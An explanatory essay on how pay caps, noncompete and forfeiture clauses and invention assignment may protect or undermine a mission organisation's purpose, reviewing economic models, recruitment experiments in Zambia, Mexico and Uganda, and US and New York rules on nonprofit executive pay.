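# Pay limits, exit restrictions and ownership of inventions as ways to protect an organisation's mission

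## What are pay limits and exit restrictions, and how could they protect a mission?

A mission organisation has a stated purpose other than profit for its owners. Examples include charities, public broadcasters, public agencies, cooperatives and some large businesses. A foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, for instance, and a trust is the only shareholder of the company behind the Guardian newspaper. Many mission organisations limit what their people may earn, restrict where they may work after leaving, or claim ownership of what they invent. Supporters expect these rules to hold an organisation to its purpose, while critics expect them to drive the best people, and their knowledge, to competitors.

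The rules are meant to guard against mission drift, an organisation's gradual move away from its stated purpose. Suppose a few lawyers start a charity to defend tenants against eviction. To cover its rent, the charity takes on some shopkeepers with lease disputes, who can pay. The work brings in money, so the charity hires more lawyers who know how to do it and gives the largest bonuses to those who win the most clients. Fifteen years later, tenants get a tenth of the lawyers' hours, although the board never decided to abandon them.

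Nonprofits already have one legal protection against this, the nondistribution constraint, which bars them from paying out their surplus to the people who control them. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann built the leading economic theory of nonprofits on this rule in 1980. He argued that buyers of hospital care, nursing homes or college degrees cannot easily judge quality, so they have reason to trust a seller whose managers cannot keep the money saved by lowering it. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, finds this theory too narrow, because nonprofits also control breweries and furniture makers, whose products any customer can judge. It argues instead that a purpose can replace shareholders as a check on managers if people believe in it, and that people believe in it more readily when the organisation gives up profit.

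Neither account has much to do with wages. A nonprofit that is barred from paying dividends can still pay salaries, and the same essay describes the managers of business-like nonprofits as typically well paid. The tenants' charity could pay out its new income through the bonus scheme without declaring a dividend. Pay limits are meant to restrict how much money can leave this way.

### Limits on pay

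A pay cap is a fixed upper limit on what a person in an organisation may earn. Italy's 2014 cap limited the pay of managers in public administration and state-owned companies to €240,000 a year, with exemptions for listed companies and companies that issue financial instruments. *Public Sector Salary Caps and the Careers of Public Managers* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers already in post kept their old pay until their three-year appointments came up for renewal. *Salary Caps in the Public Administration* (Checchi, Figari and Fiorio, 2026) describes the cap as a marginal tax rate of 100 per cent, because earners keep nothing above the threshold.

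A pay ratio limit caps the highest pay at a multiple of the lowest, or sometimes of the average, so the highest pay can rise if other pay rises too. It applies to the best-paid people for as long as they hold their posts. Israel limits executives of financial institutions to 35 times the pay of the lowest-paid employee. Bae, Gong and Tong (2023) explain in *Restricting CEO Pay Backfires* that China's 2009 rule for companies under the central government capped executives' basic salary at five times average staff pay, and their bonus at three times the basic salary. Salary and bonus together could therefore reach 20 times average staff pay, even before an adjustment for the type of firm.

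Taxes on high pay allow an organisation to pay large salaries but make them more expensive. The United States taxes most tax-exempt organisations on pay above $1 million and on large severance payments. The employer owes the tax, not the employee, according to the accounting firm RSM's *IRS Notice 2026-36 clarifies changes to section 4960* (2026). The tax once applied only to an organisation's five highest-paid employees in a given year. Under a recent change, it may apply to anyone above the threshold, the IRS explains.

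Rules on who sets pay govern how the board decides a salary, without specifying an amount. They usually exclude anyone who would benefit from the decision and call for evidence of what similar organisations pay.

### Limits on leaving

A noncompete is a contract term that bars a person from working for, or founding, a competitor for a set time after leaving. GAO's *Noncompete Agreements* (2023), a review by the US Congress's audit office, notes that these clauses typically also specify the territory and kind of work they cover. It cites two national estimates that about 18 per cent of American workers had signed one. How much a noncompete matters depends partly on its enforceability, meaning how readily local courts uphold it, which differs a good deal between countries and between American states. But the British Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of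 non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) raises the concern that workers obey even clauses that no court would enforce, because they fear the legal costs.

Garden leave has a similar effect at the employer's expense. The departing employee stays on the payroll for some months and may not work for anyone else during that time. Other terms let people take a new job but restrict what they do after leaving. A non-solicitation term stops them from approaching former clients or colleagues for a set period. A non-disparagement term forbids criticism of the former employer, sometimes with no end date, and can bind people who don't plan to join a competitor.

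Under a forfeiture clause, an employee who leaves loses pay or shares they have already earned unless they meet certain conditions, which commonly include not working for a competitor. The loss can happen when they leave, or later if they take a job that breaks the conditions. The Department for Business and Trade expects that some employers would turn to forfeiture clauses if Britain banned noncompetes.

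The remaining two constraints are cooling-off rules and invention assignment. A cooling-off rule is a legal limit on what a former public official may do for private employers for a set time after leaving office. Invention assignment is a contract term, usually signed when an employee is hired, that transfers ownership of what they invent while employed to the employer. The employer keeps those inventions after the employee leaves, but the term doesn't restrict where the employee works next.

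### Protection and failure

Any of these rules might protect a mission by changing who joins. If the tenants' charity pays a third less than commercial firms, a lawyer who mainly wants money will probably look elsewhere, and a larger share of the remaining applicants will care about tenants. Economists have built models of motivated workers in which low pay filters applicants this way.

A second kind of protection removes money as a reason for people already in the organisation to bend its purpose, whatever their reasons for joining. Under a binding pay cap, the charity's director earns no more by switching from tenants to shopkeepers. Whether this is a benefit depends on the organisation's purpose. Bae and colleagues found that after China's rule took effect, the pay of the chief executives it covered followed their firms' results less closely. They consider this harmful because it gave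 the executives less reason to perform. For a charity that fears its staff are chasing revenue, the purpose of the cap is to cut the link between revenue and pay.

Exit restrictions and invention assignment are meant to keep people and knowledge inside the organisation. Employers in GAO's survey most often said they used noncompetes to protect confidential information. A mission organisation can add that someone else might use the same know-how for a quite different purpose. Pay caps don't help keep people and knowledge inside, and probably make it harder, because they make leaving more attractive. An organisation that caps pay may therefore want a noncompete to keep people who would otherwise leave because of the cap.

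That combination carries a risk, since a noncompete also binds people who want to leave because they think the organisation has drifted from its mission. Former employees of OpenAI founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021 out of concern about AI safety. A noncompete that stopped them would have kept their know-how inside OpenAI for a while, but whether it would have served OpenAI's stated mission is much less clear.

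The most familiar way for a constraint to fail is that able people leave. A person's outside option is the best job they could get elsewhere, judged on pay and other terms. It tends to improve with ability, while a cap is the same for everyone. Suppose two managers each earn €280,000 when a cap of €240,000 is introduced. The abler one could earn €300,000 in a private firm, and the other €200,000. Before the cap, the abler manager stayed because she valued the work, or the pension, more than the extra €20,000. The cap widens the gap to €60,000, and she leaves. Her colleague stays because he would earn even less elsewhere. Leavers who are on average more able than those who stay are called positively selected leavers. Di Porto and colleagues build their study on this reasoning, which also implies that a cap can be harmless where private firms have no use for managers' skills, because it lowers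 their pay without causing them to leave.

Pay low enough to put off greedy people may also stop able people from applying, including some who care about the mission but have a family to house. Resignation figures do not include these people, because they never joined.

People may also evade the rule. Bae and colleagues compared the Chinese firms under the 2009 limit with firms outside it. Relative to the comparison firms, chief executives' cash pay fell by 17.7 per cent, while spending on travel, entertainment, company cars and similar perks rose by 23 per cent. A standard measure of money siphoned out of firms through loans rose by about as much as perks. The perks figure is indirect evidence because it includes ordinary business costs, but perks rose more where pay was cut more, as one would expect if executives were making up their losses. Bae and colleagues caution that the finding may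 not carry over to market economies.

### What a study has to measure

To tell whether these measures are protecting a mission or failing to, a researcher needs to know four things: how many people leave, how able they are, where they go, and what happens to the organisation's work. Any one of these can change the conclusion drawn from the other three. Twenty resignations may help the mission if those people had joined for the money. When a brilliant lawyer leaves a tenants' charity, the loss matters less if she joins another one than if she takes her methods to a firm that acts for landlords.

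Most studies cover only the first two or three. Di Porto and colleagues had unusually complete records, which let them follow Italian managers from public posts into private firms and estimate their ability. They found that by 2020 the cap had made managers about 5 percentage points more likely to be working in the private sector. They leave the effect of the departures on public services to future research. Their measure of ability is based on wages, so a person scores highly by earning more than others would at the same employers. This is a fair guide to market value, but it cannot identify the people most devoted to a public purpose, whom a mission organisation would least like to lose.

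Researchers who measure results often measure financial ones. Bae and colleagues found that return on sales fell in the Chinese firms under the limit. They contrast this with a 2020 study by Abudy, Amiram, Rozenbaum and Shust, which found that the shares of 20 Israeli financial firms rose on news of that country's pay limit. These findings are useful to investors, but they don't show whether a pay limit keeps a charity or a public broadcaster to its purpose.

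Nurses' pay in England is nearly the same everywhere, so it falls further behind what other employers pay in areas where wages are high. Propper and van Reenen (2010), in *Can Pay Regulation Kill?*, found that a 10 per cent higher outside wage was associated with a 7 per cent higher death rate among patients admitted with emergency heart attacks. A cap on a few executives' pay might not have this effect, but the result shows that a pay rule can measurably harm the people an organisation exists to serve.

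### How difference-in-differences works

Much of the evidence on pay limits and exit restrictions comes from difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group.

Suppose a country caps museum pay at €100,000. In the year before the cap, 10 of every 100 curators above that level resigned, and in the year after it, 18 did. The cap seems to have cost 8 resignations per 100. But private galleries were hiring that year, and among curators who earned a little under €100,000, whom the cap did not touch, resignations rose from 9 per 100 to 14. That group's rise of 5 is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. The effect of the cap is the difference between the two differences:

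(18 − 10) − (14 − 9) = 3 resignations per 100.

The answer depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cap. If the galleries wanted to hire only the most senior curators, resignations above €100,000 would have risen faster even without the cap, and 3 is too high. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, which can make the assumption more plausible but can't prove that it holds for the year of the cap. The cap can also affect the comparison group. A curator on €95,000 may resign because the cap rules out her next pay rise, and then 3 is too low. Di Porto and colleagues tested for this by comparing Italian managers just under the cap with others further below it, and found only small differences that could be due to chance.

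The textbook case is David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage. As *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) describes, they compared fast-food employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, with employment in Pennsylvania over the same months.

When places adopt a rule in different years, as American states have done with limits on noncompetes, the standard regression partly uses early adopters as the comparison for later ones. In principle, it can then show a loss even when every true effect was a gain. The discovery of this problem cast doubt on a large body of older work. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-run 1,430 such analyses from 116 economics papers and compared the old method with two newer ones. The sign of the estimate flipped in 12.0 to 14.9 per cent of comparisons,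 often just because of noise. Hull estimates a 0.7 to 2.4 per cent chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. So a study's use of the older method is a weak reason to dismiss it. The study may still be open to doubt over parallel trends, which the newer methods also assume and Hull's exercise does not test.

The method also misses people who saw the advertised salary and never applied, because payroll records list only those an organisation employed. To learn how pay affects who joins, a researcher has to vary the pay on offer and see who applies.

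## Does lower pay attract people who care more about the mission?

An employer can use an exam to test whether a lawyer knows housing law, but it can't see whether she cares about tenants, and any applicant can say she does. Low pay is supposed to attract committed people because a lawyer who doesn't care about tenants is less likely to give up salary to take the job.

Handy and Katz (1998), in *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations*, applied this reasoning to managers. In their model, candidates differ in ability and motivation, and the employer can test only for ability. Delfgaauw and Dur (2002), in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, explain that such an employer gains by committing to a low wage, because it can then be certain that anyone who applies is motivated. But according to *The Moral High Ground* (2007), a survey of Canadian nonprofit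 directors, Handy and Katz paired low wages with benefits such as autonomy, flexible work and secure tenure, and argued that the whole package must be competitive.

### Why a higher wage might attract the wrong people

Heyes (2003), in *The Economics of Vocation*, made the argument about nurses. Let w be a nurse's wage and r the pay a person could get elsewhere. Some people have a vocation, which makes nursing itself worth an extra amount v to them. A person without a vocation applies if w is greater than r, and a person with one applies if w + v is greater than r. Let π be the share of the population with a vocation, and F(x) the share of people whose outside pay is below x. The share of applicants who have a vocation is then

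πF(w + v) / [πF(w + v) + (1 − π)F(w)].

Suppose half the population has a vocation for nursing that is worth €20,000 a year to them, and what people could earn elsewhere is spread evenly between zero and €100,000. At a wage of €20,000, 40 per cent of people with a vocation and 20 per cent of those without one apply, so two thirds of applicants have a vocation. At €60,000, the rates are 80 and 60 per cent, and the share with a vocation falls to 57 per cent. Heyes proves that this share falls as the wage rises for a broad family of pay distributions. In this model, nurses with a vocation give better care than any contract could enforce, so average care gets worse as their share falls.

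But the number of applicants with a vocation also doubles in the same example. The higher wage does harm only if the hospital cannot identify them, and Heyes accepts that raising pay would become easier if tests could detect a vocation. In the model, committed nurses value time with patients, not paperwork, so a hospital can also attract them without cutting pay by giving them more of that time.

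*Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse* (2006), a reply in a nursing journal, objects that some caring nurses need a well-paid job to support their families. It adds that Heyes's reasoning, taken to an extreme, would favour staffing hospitals with volunteers. Fedele (2015), in *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses*, thinks the prediction conflicts with the evidence and proposes a model that separates intrinsic from extrinsic motivation.

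Delfgaauw and Dur also consider the risk that a post stays empty. In their model, an employer has one vacancy, and each potential applicant may or may not see the advertisement. A very low wage appeals only to the most motivated people, who might all miss the advertisement. A higher wage makes the post easier to fill but lowers the average motivation of applicants. The best wage for the employer balances these effects, so it is usually above the lowest that anyone would accept.

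Their model also implies that employers must promise a minimum wage to attract applicants, which is awkward for supporters of pay caps. Applying takes time and effort. If the employer promises nothing in advance, applicants can expect an offer just good enough to accept, which does not make up for this effort. The least motivated drop out. The employer can then offer the rest even less, so more drop out, until nobody applies. A guaranteed minimum wage prevents this, but a maximum wage does not help. Delfgaauw and Dur's reasoning thus supports promising a modest salary in advance, which an organisation with a pay cap can do by publishing its salary scale.

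### Matching people to missions

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) gives a different explanation for low pay in mission organisations. In its model, employers can see who is motivated, so they don't need low pay to filter applicants. They can pay less because they have hired people who want the work to succeed.

Suppose a school values the success of a new reading programme at €50,000. A teacher's effort determines the chance of success, but the school cannot observe her effort, so it pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus b if the programme succeeds. This example ignores the fixed wage. The teacher also values success for its own sake by an amount θ, which is large if she shares the school's idea of good teaching and small if she doesn't.

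The teacher gains b + θ from success, and each extra bit of effort is harder for her than the last. In the model, her best effort is therefore proportional to b + θ. Suppose every €1,000 of b + θ adds one percentage point to the chance of success.

The school gains €50,000 minus b. A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the school with less of the gain. Its best choice, in thousands of euros, is half the difference between the two valuations:

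b = (50 − θ) / 2.

If the teacher values success at least as much as the school does, the best bonus is zero.

Suppose two teachers are equally able, but one dislikes the school's methods and has a θ of 10, while the other believes in them and has a θ of 30. The first teacher's bonus is €20,000 and her chance of success is 30 per cent, so the school's expected gain is 30 per cent of €30,000, or €9,000. The second teacher puts in more effort for a bonus of only €10,000, which raises the chance of success to 40 per cent and the school's expected gain to €16,000.

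Besley and Ghatak show that a labour market is stable only when people work for employers who share their idea of the mission. Well-matched pairs create more value, so a school and a teacher who suit each other but are in mismatched arrangements can always agree on terms that leave both better off.

Competition can still push up a committed person's pay. The well-matched teacher's expected benefit from her job, after the cost of her effort, is €8,000. If another employer offers her the equivalent of €12,500, the school must double her bonus from 10 to 20 to keep her, so she would leave if a rule held it at 10. A teacher with the same offer and a θ of 10 would need a bonus of 40. The school can therefore keep a committed teacher for a smaller bonus, but how much it must pay her still depends on what other employers offer.

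In this model low pay is a result of good matching, so cutting the pay of people who dislike the mission would not make them like it. Matching does protect a mission, though, because committed staff lose motivation when their employer changes direction. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovations that make financial sense. Such resistance is a fault in an agency that needs to modernise, but it would help a tenants' charity keep to its mission if its managers wanted to move into commercial leases.

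Some pay data fit the model. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2015) found that nonprofits in California paid lower wages than for-profit employers and used less incentive pay. The wage gap grew with skill.

However, nonprofit workers can also earn less because they would earn less anywhere. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move* (2020) used tax records to follow workers who changed employers. The average nonprofit worker earned 5.5 per cent less than the average for-profit worker, but differences between the workers accounted for four fifths of the gap. The same person gave up only about 1 per cent of pay by working at a nonprofit, which is too little to deter many people. The penalty was much larger in classic charities than in nonprofits that resemble businesses, so low pay may deter more people there.

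### Who stays under a cap

A simple rule shows what happens when people differ in market value as well as commitment. A person stays in a job if

w + m ≥ r,

where w is pay, m is the money value she places on serving the mission, and r is her outside option. Suppose a cap holds pay at 200, in thousands of euros a year, and three people decide whether to stay.

| Person | Outside option (r) | Value of the mission (m) | Pay plus mission (w + m) | Lowest pay accepted (r − m) | Decision |
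|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 300 | 120 | 320 | 180 | Stays |
| B | 500 | 120 | 320 | 380 | Leaves |
| C | 180 | 0 | 200 | 180 | Stays |

B cares about the mission as much as A does, but leaves because other employers value her more. C stays despite not caring about the mission, because no other employer would pay as much. If outside options reflect ability, the organisation has lost a very able employee who was committed to the mission and kept a weak performer who is indifferent to it.

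The cap screens people by the lowest pay they will accept, which is the gap between r and m. That figure depends on both their commitment and their market value. It is 180 for both A and C, so no cap can keep one and lose the other. If the organisation lowered the cap to 170, both would leave.

The cap does keep out some of the people its supporters worry about. Suppose D could earn 250 elsewhere and has no interest in the mission. D won't work for 200 but would work for the 380 that B requires. If the organisation can tell B from D at an interview, it does better to pay 380 and hire B. Otherwise, it has to decide whether keeping D out is worth losing B.

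None of the models from Heyes, Delfgaauw and Dur, or Besley and Ghatak fully captures B's departure. Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone is equally able, and Delfgaauw and Dur give everyone the same outside option. Heyes lets outside pay vary, but a nurse with a vocation who could earn far more elsewhere gives no better care than any other nurse with a vocation, so losing her harms the hospital no more than losing one of the others. Handy and Katz include ability but, as Delfgaauw and Dur point out, also assume an endless supply of applicants of every type, so the organisation can always find another highly able, committed applicant willing to work for less.

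Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, modelled ability and commitment together and reached a more hopeful conclusion about higher rewards. Able people have better options elsewhere, so those who apply to a mission organisation must care a lot about its work. At a salary of 380, someone who could earn 500 elsewhere applies only if the mission is worth at least 120 to her, while someone who could earn only 250 may apply for the money. Higher rewards may therefore lower the average commitment of applicants without lowering the commitment of the most able, so an organisation that hires the most able applicants avoids the loss it would suffer by hiring at random.

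### Recruitment experiments in Zambia, Mexico and Uganda

Ashraf and colleagues tested this prediction in 2010, when Zambia's government was recruiting health workers for 167 rural communities. They randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. In one group, the recruitment posters listed service to the community as the main benefit of the job. In the other, the posters listed the chance to advance to positions such as nurse or clinical officer. Neither poster mentioned a salary, which the government had not yet set, so the experiment varied career prospects and not pay.

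The career posters drew applicants with higher exam scores, 24.8 against 23.3 on average. They scored lower on prosociality (concern for others), 2.34 against 2.51, although chance could explain that difference. Among the top-ranked candidates in each place there was no gap in prosociality, as the model predicts, but the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive. Selection panels favoured strong exam results, so the people they hired in the career districts were more able and about equally prosocial.

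Career prospects might also make people work harder once they have the job. To rule this out, the researchers made sure that every recruit learned about the same prospects during a year of joint training, so any later difference in performance should come from who had joined. Recruits from the career districts visited 29 per cent more households and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight young children in their districts fell by 25 per cent relative to the other districts. These recruits also stayed in the job as long as the others, and by 2019 only five of the 307 people who started work had applied for higher professional training.

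Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi varied the salary in an experiment published in 2013. Mexico's government wanted 350 agents to improve public services in poor and violent areas. It advertised the job at 5,000 pesos a month in 65 randomly chosen places and at 3,750 pesos in 41 others. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their last job, which was between the two offers.

J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* that the higher salary attracted people who had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test, a modest but useful difference, and 0.09 standard deviations higher on a scale of public service motivation, which covers compassion and belief in social justice. J-PAL suggests that the traits behind public service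 motivation may be similar to those the market rewards. If so, people like B are common, and low pay turns away committed people as well as talented ones.

The higher salary also raised acceptance of job offers from 43 to 58 per cent. At the lower salary, acceptance was 50 percentage points lower for jobs in the least developed municipality than for jobs in the most developed, a gap that disappeared at the higher salary. A government that paid less would have had trouble staffing the communities the programme was created to serve. The experiment did not measure how well the agents worked after they were hired.

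In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) found the opposite effect on motivation in Uganda. The nongovernmental organisation BRAC was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households, give health advice and sell products such as soap and pain relievers. Their earnings varied widely, so Deserranno could advertise the same job in three ways. Some women read that they would earn at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), some that they could earn up to 30,000, and some that they could earn up to 200,000 (about $59).

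The highest advertised earnings figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health work before were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* gives the likely reason. In a separate group who only answered questions about the job, people shown the highest figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think the job put earning money ahead of social goals, from a base of 40.3 per cent. Promoters recruited with the lowest figure later carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. Those recruited with the highest were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

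The quitting is weaker evidence about motivation than the applications are. Women who had read "up to 200,000 shillings" and then earned far less had a reason to leave, whatever their motives for joining. Ashraf and colleagues describe the 14-point gap as promoters' response to earning less than they expected. Disappointment may also have reduced their effort, but it cannot explain why experienced volunteers did not apply, because they decided that before earning anything.

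### Why the results differ

The size of the pay difference is one likely cause. In Mexico, the higher salary was a third above the lower one, and both were plausible for a government job. In Uganda, the highest figure was nearly 29 times the lowest. Applicants can infer something about the job from an offer that large, especially when they know little else about it. BRAC's promoters gave health advice and sold goods, so a woman reading the leaflet could reasonably take high earnings to mean that the job was mostly sales. Deserranno found that women expected the job to benefit the community less when it paid more.

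The Zambian posters sent a different signal because they associated the job with nurses and doctors, and choosing a career in medicine doesn't suggest that someone is indifferent to patients. When Ashraf and colleagues asked recruits to divide 50 beans among the possible benefits of the job, those who had seen the career poster put more on career opportunities and fewer on community service and respect. The groups did not differ on the other benefits, so the poster probably had not changed what recruits expected the work or the pay to be.

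The type of work may also matter. A Ugandan promoter could spend her limited hours selling soap or checking on pregnant women, and someone who joined for the money might well prefer selling soap. Zambia's health workers had no sales income to pursue. They also took full civil service posts, whereas Ugandan women could become promoters and keep their main occupation. In Ashraf and colleagues' model, able applicants are committed because they give up something valuable to take the job. This reasoning is much weaker when applicants can keep their main occupation.

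Hiring methods also differed. Zambia had more than seven applicants for each post, and panels of five compared their school results. In Uganda, one BRAC officer chose from two or three women. The Zambian system could better benefit from a stronger pool and reject people whom the career poster had attracted for the wrong reasons.

These explanations are compatible, and three experiments in different countries cannot distinguish between them. Together, the experiments give little support to a general rule that lower pay attracts more committed people. They do give a mission organisation a reason to be careful about how it advertises a high salary, particularly if outsiders could mistake it for a business. BRAC responded to the Ugandan findings by emphasising the voluntary side of the job and playing down the earnings.

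### Can pay weaken motivation people already have?

Pay might also affect motivation after hiring. Economists call it crowding out when a payment weakens a person's own wish to do the work. In the school example, raising the well-matched teacher's bonus from 10 to 20 would normally raise the chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent. If the larger bonus made her feel like a salesperson and cut θ from 30 to 15, the chance would fall to 35 per cent. Besley and Ghatak assume that pay does not affect θ, and they name crowding out as a question for further work.

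One explanation for crowding out is that an employer knows more than a worker about how attractive a task is, so a generous reward may lead the worker to suspect that the task is unpleasant. Delfgaauw and Dur attribute this explanation to the economists Bénabou and Tirole.

*When financial incentives backfire* (2020) describes a direct test, again with community health workers in Uganda. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to sell a treatment for childhood diarrhoea door to door and keep the profits, and others to deliver it free. The sellers made substantially fewer visits, even though they had more to gain from each one. Because the assignment was random, this did not happen because greedier people chose to sell. Crowding out may not be the whole explanation either, since asking poor neighbours for money is harder and less pleasant than giving them free medicine.

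Some rewards seem to improve motivation or performance. Ashraf and colleagues cite research by Bertrand and co-authors, who found that better promotion prospects made Indian civil servants more effective. The reply to Heyes in the nursing journal argues that higher wages can strengthen motivation when they serve as recognition.

Crowding out is a better argument against commissions and bonuses than against high salaries. The Ugandan sellers earned money from each sale, so every visit became a commercial transaction. A fixed salary, even one of €300,000, is not tied to any particular task. A charity worried about crowding out could stop paying staff bonuses for winning clients and still pay its director well.

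### What the experiments leave open about senior experts

The people in these experiments had modest job alternatives. In the Zambian districts, just over half of those with the schooling to apply were out of work or in unpaid work, and about 70 per cent of the applicants were farmers. A career poster could change many such people's decisions. A leading surgeon or engineer may have an offer worth several times a mission organisation's salary, so a raise of a third, like the one in Mexico, might not change her decision.

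The experiments also measured averages across hundreds of applicants, but an organisation that depends on five specialists needs to know which of them will leave. If the only person who understands a crucial system leaves, the average commitment of the other four does little to make up for the loss.

Low pay is probably also less useful as a filter at this level. An employer hiring a senior specialist can usually look at twenty years of her work, ask former colleagues about her and see which offers she has turned down. This is better evidence of commitment than her willingness to accept a low salary. By Heyes's reasoning, the case for low pay weakens as employers get better at recognising a vocation.

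A cap on existing pay also affects people who have already joined, and evidence from recruitment posters does not cover them. Someone who accepted a job at €280,000 may resent a cut to €200,000, even if she would once have accepted €200,000 without complaint. Evidence on such people has to come from actual caps, like the Italian one, or from nonprofit chief executives who took pay cuts.

Finally, an entry-level health worker has almost no power to change a health ministry's purpose, while a director can shift a charity from serving tenants to serving shopkeepers within a few years. An uncommitted director is therefore much more dangerous to the mission, which makes it more valuable to screen directors for commitment. But screening them through low pay also does more harm, because the gap between nonprofit and for-profit wages grows with skill, and the committed people low pay drives away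 are the hardest to replace.

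## What happens when nonprofit executives' pay is limited?

American nonprofits must report their senior people's pay to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Researchers can use these filings to follow thousands of chief executives before and after a rule changes. No federal rule sets a maximum salary, but researchers have several other rules to study.

### What federal law allows

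The basic requirement is that pay must be reasonable. If the IRS finds a package excessive, it can impose penalty taxes on the executive who received it and the board members who approved it. According to *Regulating CEO Pay* (Babenko, Bennett and Sen, 2021), a board can protect itself by approving the pay in advance, comparing it with pay elsewhere and recording how it reached the decision. A hospital whose board finds that similar hospitals pay $2 million can therefore pay $2 million, and if they all raise their pay, the reasonable amount rises too.

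California wrote a similar standard into state law in 2004, requiring executive pay at nonprofits to be "just and reasonable". Babenko and colleagues cite two studies that found pay rose afterwards.

Congress added the tax on pay above $1 million in 2017, as section 4960 of the tax code. The rate equals the corporate tax rate, currently 21 per cent (Ropes & Gray, *IRS Announces Intent to Issue Regulations on Expanded Executive Compensation Excise Tax*, 2026). A charity that pays its chief executive $1.5 million owes 21 per cent of $500,000, or $105,000, even if the salary is reasonable. Pay for medical and veterinary services does not count, according to the legal website PolicyRisk, so a surgeon can earn $3 million for operating without the hospital owing the tax.

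The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 extended the tax beyond each organisation's five best-paid employees, for tax years that begin after December 31, 2025. The IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026) confirms that anyone the tax has once covered stays covered, and says the IRS intends to keep an exception for people from related organisations who do only limited work for the nonprofit. The extension matters most to employers with many highly paid specialists. A research institute that pays ten scientists $1.2 million each would have owed $210,000 in its first year under the old rule, and owes $420,000 under the new one.

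Public companies lose a tax deduction when they pay their top executives more than $1 million, and Congress meant the section 4960 excise tax to be the nonprofit equivalent. *The Fallacies Behind the Excise Tax on Excessive Charity Compensation*, a law review article, calls the tax misguided and warns that it may harm charities. It argues that nonprofits respond to taxes differently from companies because they have different governance and worry more about what the public thinks of their overheads. A charity that leaves its director's pay unchanged also has to pay the tax with money it could have spent on its mission.

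### New York's limit on state money

New York came closer to a hard cap. Governor Andrew Cuomo issued Executive Order 38 in January 2012, after press reports of high pay at nonprofit health providers that got much of their income from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. State agencies then wrote rules based on a $199,000 limit on executive pay. The rules applied to organisations that received more than $500,000 a year in state money and got at least 30 per cent of their in-state revenue from it. Clinical staff were exempt, and a provider could ask for a waiver if the limit would damage its services.

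The limit had two versions, as DiFiore (2018) explained for the state's highest court in *Matter of LeadingAge N.Y., Inc. v Shah*. The "hard cap" stopped providers from using state money to pay an executive more than $199,000. The "soft cap" penalised pay above that amount from any source, but only if it exceeded what three quarters of comparable executives earned or if the board had not properly approved it. The court upheld the hard cap because the health department had authority over how providers spent state funds. It struck down the soft cap because the legislature had given the department no such authority over their other income.

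Fernandez (2018) pointed out in *Court of Appeals Seriously Weakens Executive Pay Cap* that providers could then pay executives any amount, as long as the part above $199,000 did not come from the state. A clinic that also receives donations can easily arrange this. To pay its director $300,000, it can use $101,000 in donations that used to cover nurses' wages, and pay the nurses from state funds instead. The limit therefore effectively constrained only providers with little other income.

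Cuomo's successor, Kathy Hochul, did not renew the order in October 2021. Two agencies proposed repealing their rules in March 2022, according to Barclay Damon's *NYS Executive Order 38 Sunset* (2022). The health department announced that June that its limits were no longer necessary, according to PKF O'Connor Davies' *New York State Governor Rescinds Executive Order 38* (2022). The order was a weak test of whether executives leave when a charity cannot pay them more, because there were so many ways around it.

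### The tax on pay above $1 million

Section 4960 gives better evidence. In *The Impact of Section 4960 Excise Tax on Nonprofit Executive Compensation*, Balsam, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested whether highly paid employees bear part of the tax through lower pay, using a difference-in-differences analysis of nearly 40,000 annual pay records. The results held when they changed the comparison group, for example to people who earned over $1 million but were not covered by the tax, or to exempt medical professionals.

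The average pay of affected executives kept rising after the tax was introduced, but more slowly than pay in the comparison group. Pay cuts also became more likely. Turnover among affected chief executives increased, and their replacements took even steeper cuts. Balsam, Hall and colleagues think chief executives and boards came into conflict over who should bear the tax.

Suppose a chief executive earns $1.5 million and her board refuses to spend more than that on her pay and the tax on it combined. The board has to cut her pay by nearly 6 per cent, to about $1.413 million. If the lowest pay she would accept is $1.45 million, she leaves.

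Higher turnover is not necessarily bad for the organisation. A successor who accepts lower pay may be just as good, which would mean the charity had been paying more than it needed to. Or the successor may be less experienced. The figures on pay and turnover do not show which is true.

Recorded pay may also exaggerate how much executives lost. Maas (2023), in *Tax Planning by Tax-Exempt Organizations*, likewise found slower pay growth at affected nonprofits, which also became more likely to lend money to their officers or expand existing loans. Maas describes this as a creative redesign of pay. The lending resembles the rise in perks at Chinese state firms after their pay limit, and it makes executives' rewards harder for donors to compare.

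### Keeping chief executives out of their own pay discussions

New York's Nonprofit Revitalization Act, which took effect in July 2014, left the amount of pay to the board. It barred people from attending or voting when the board discussed their own pay. The chief executive is typically the only employee on the board, so the rule mostly affected chief executives.

Babenko and colleagues studied the effect using tax filings from 14,765 nonprofits across the United States between 2009 and 2017. They compared chief executives in New York with those in other states, and also with other executives at their own organisations, whose pay the rule hardly affected. The second comparison helps separate the rule's effect from a local slump in nonprofit pay, which would probably affect a chief executive and her deputies alike.

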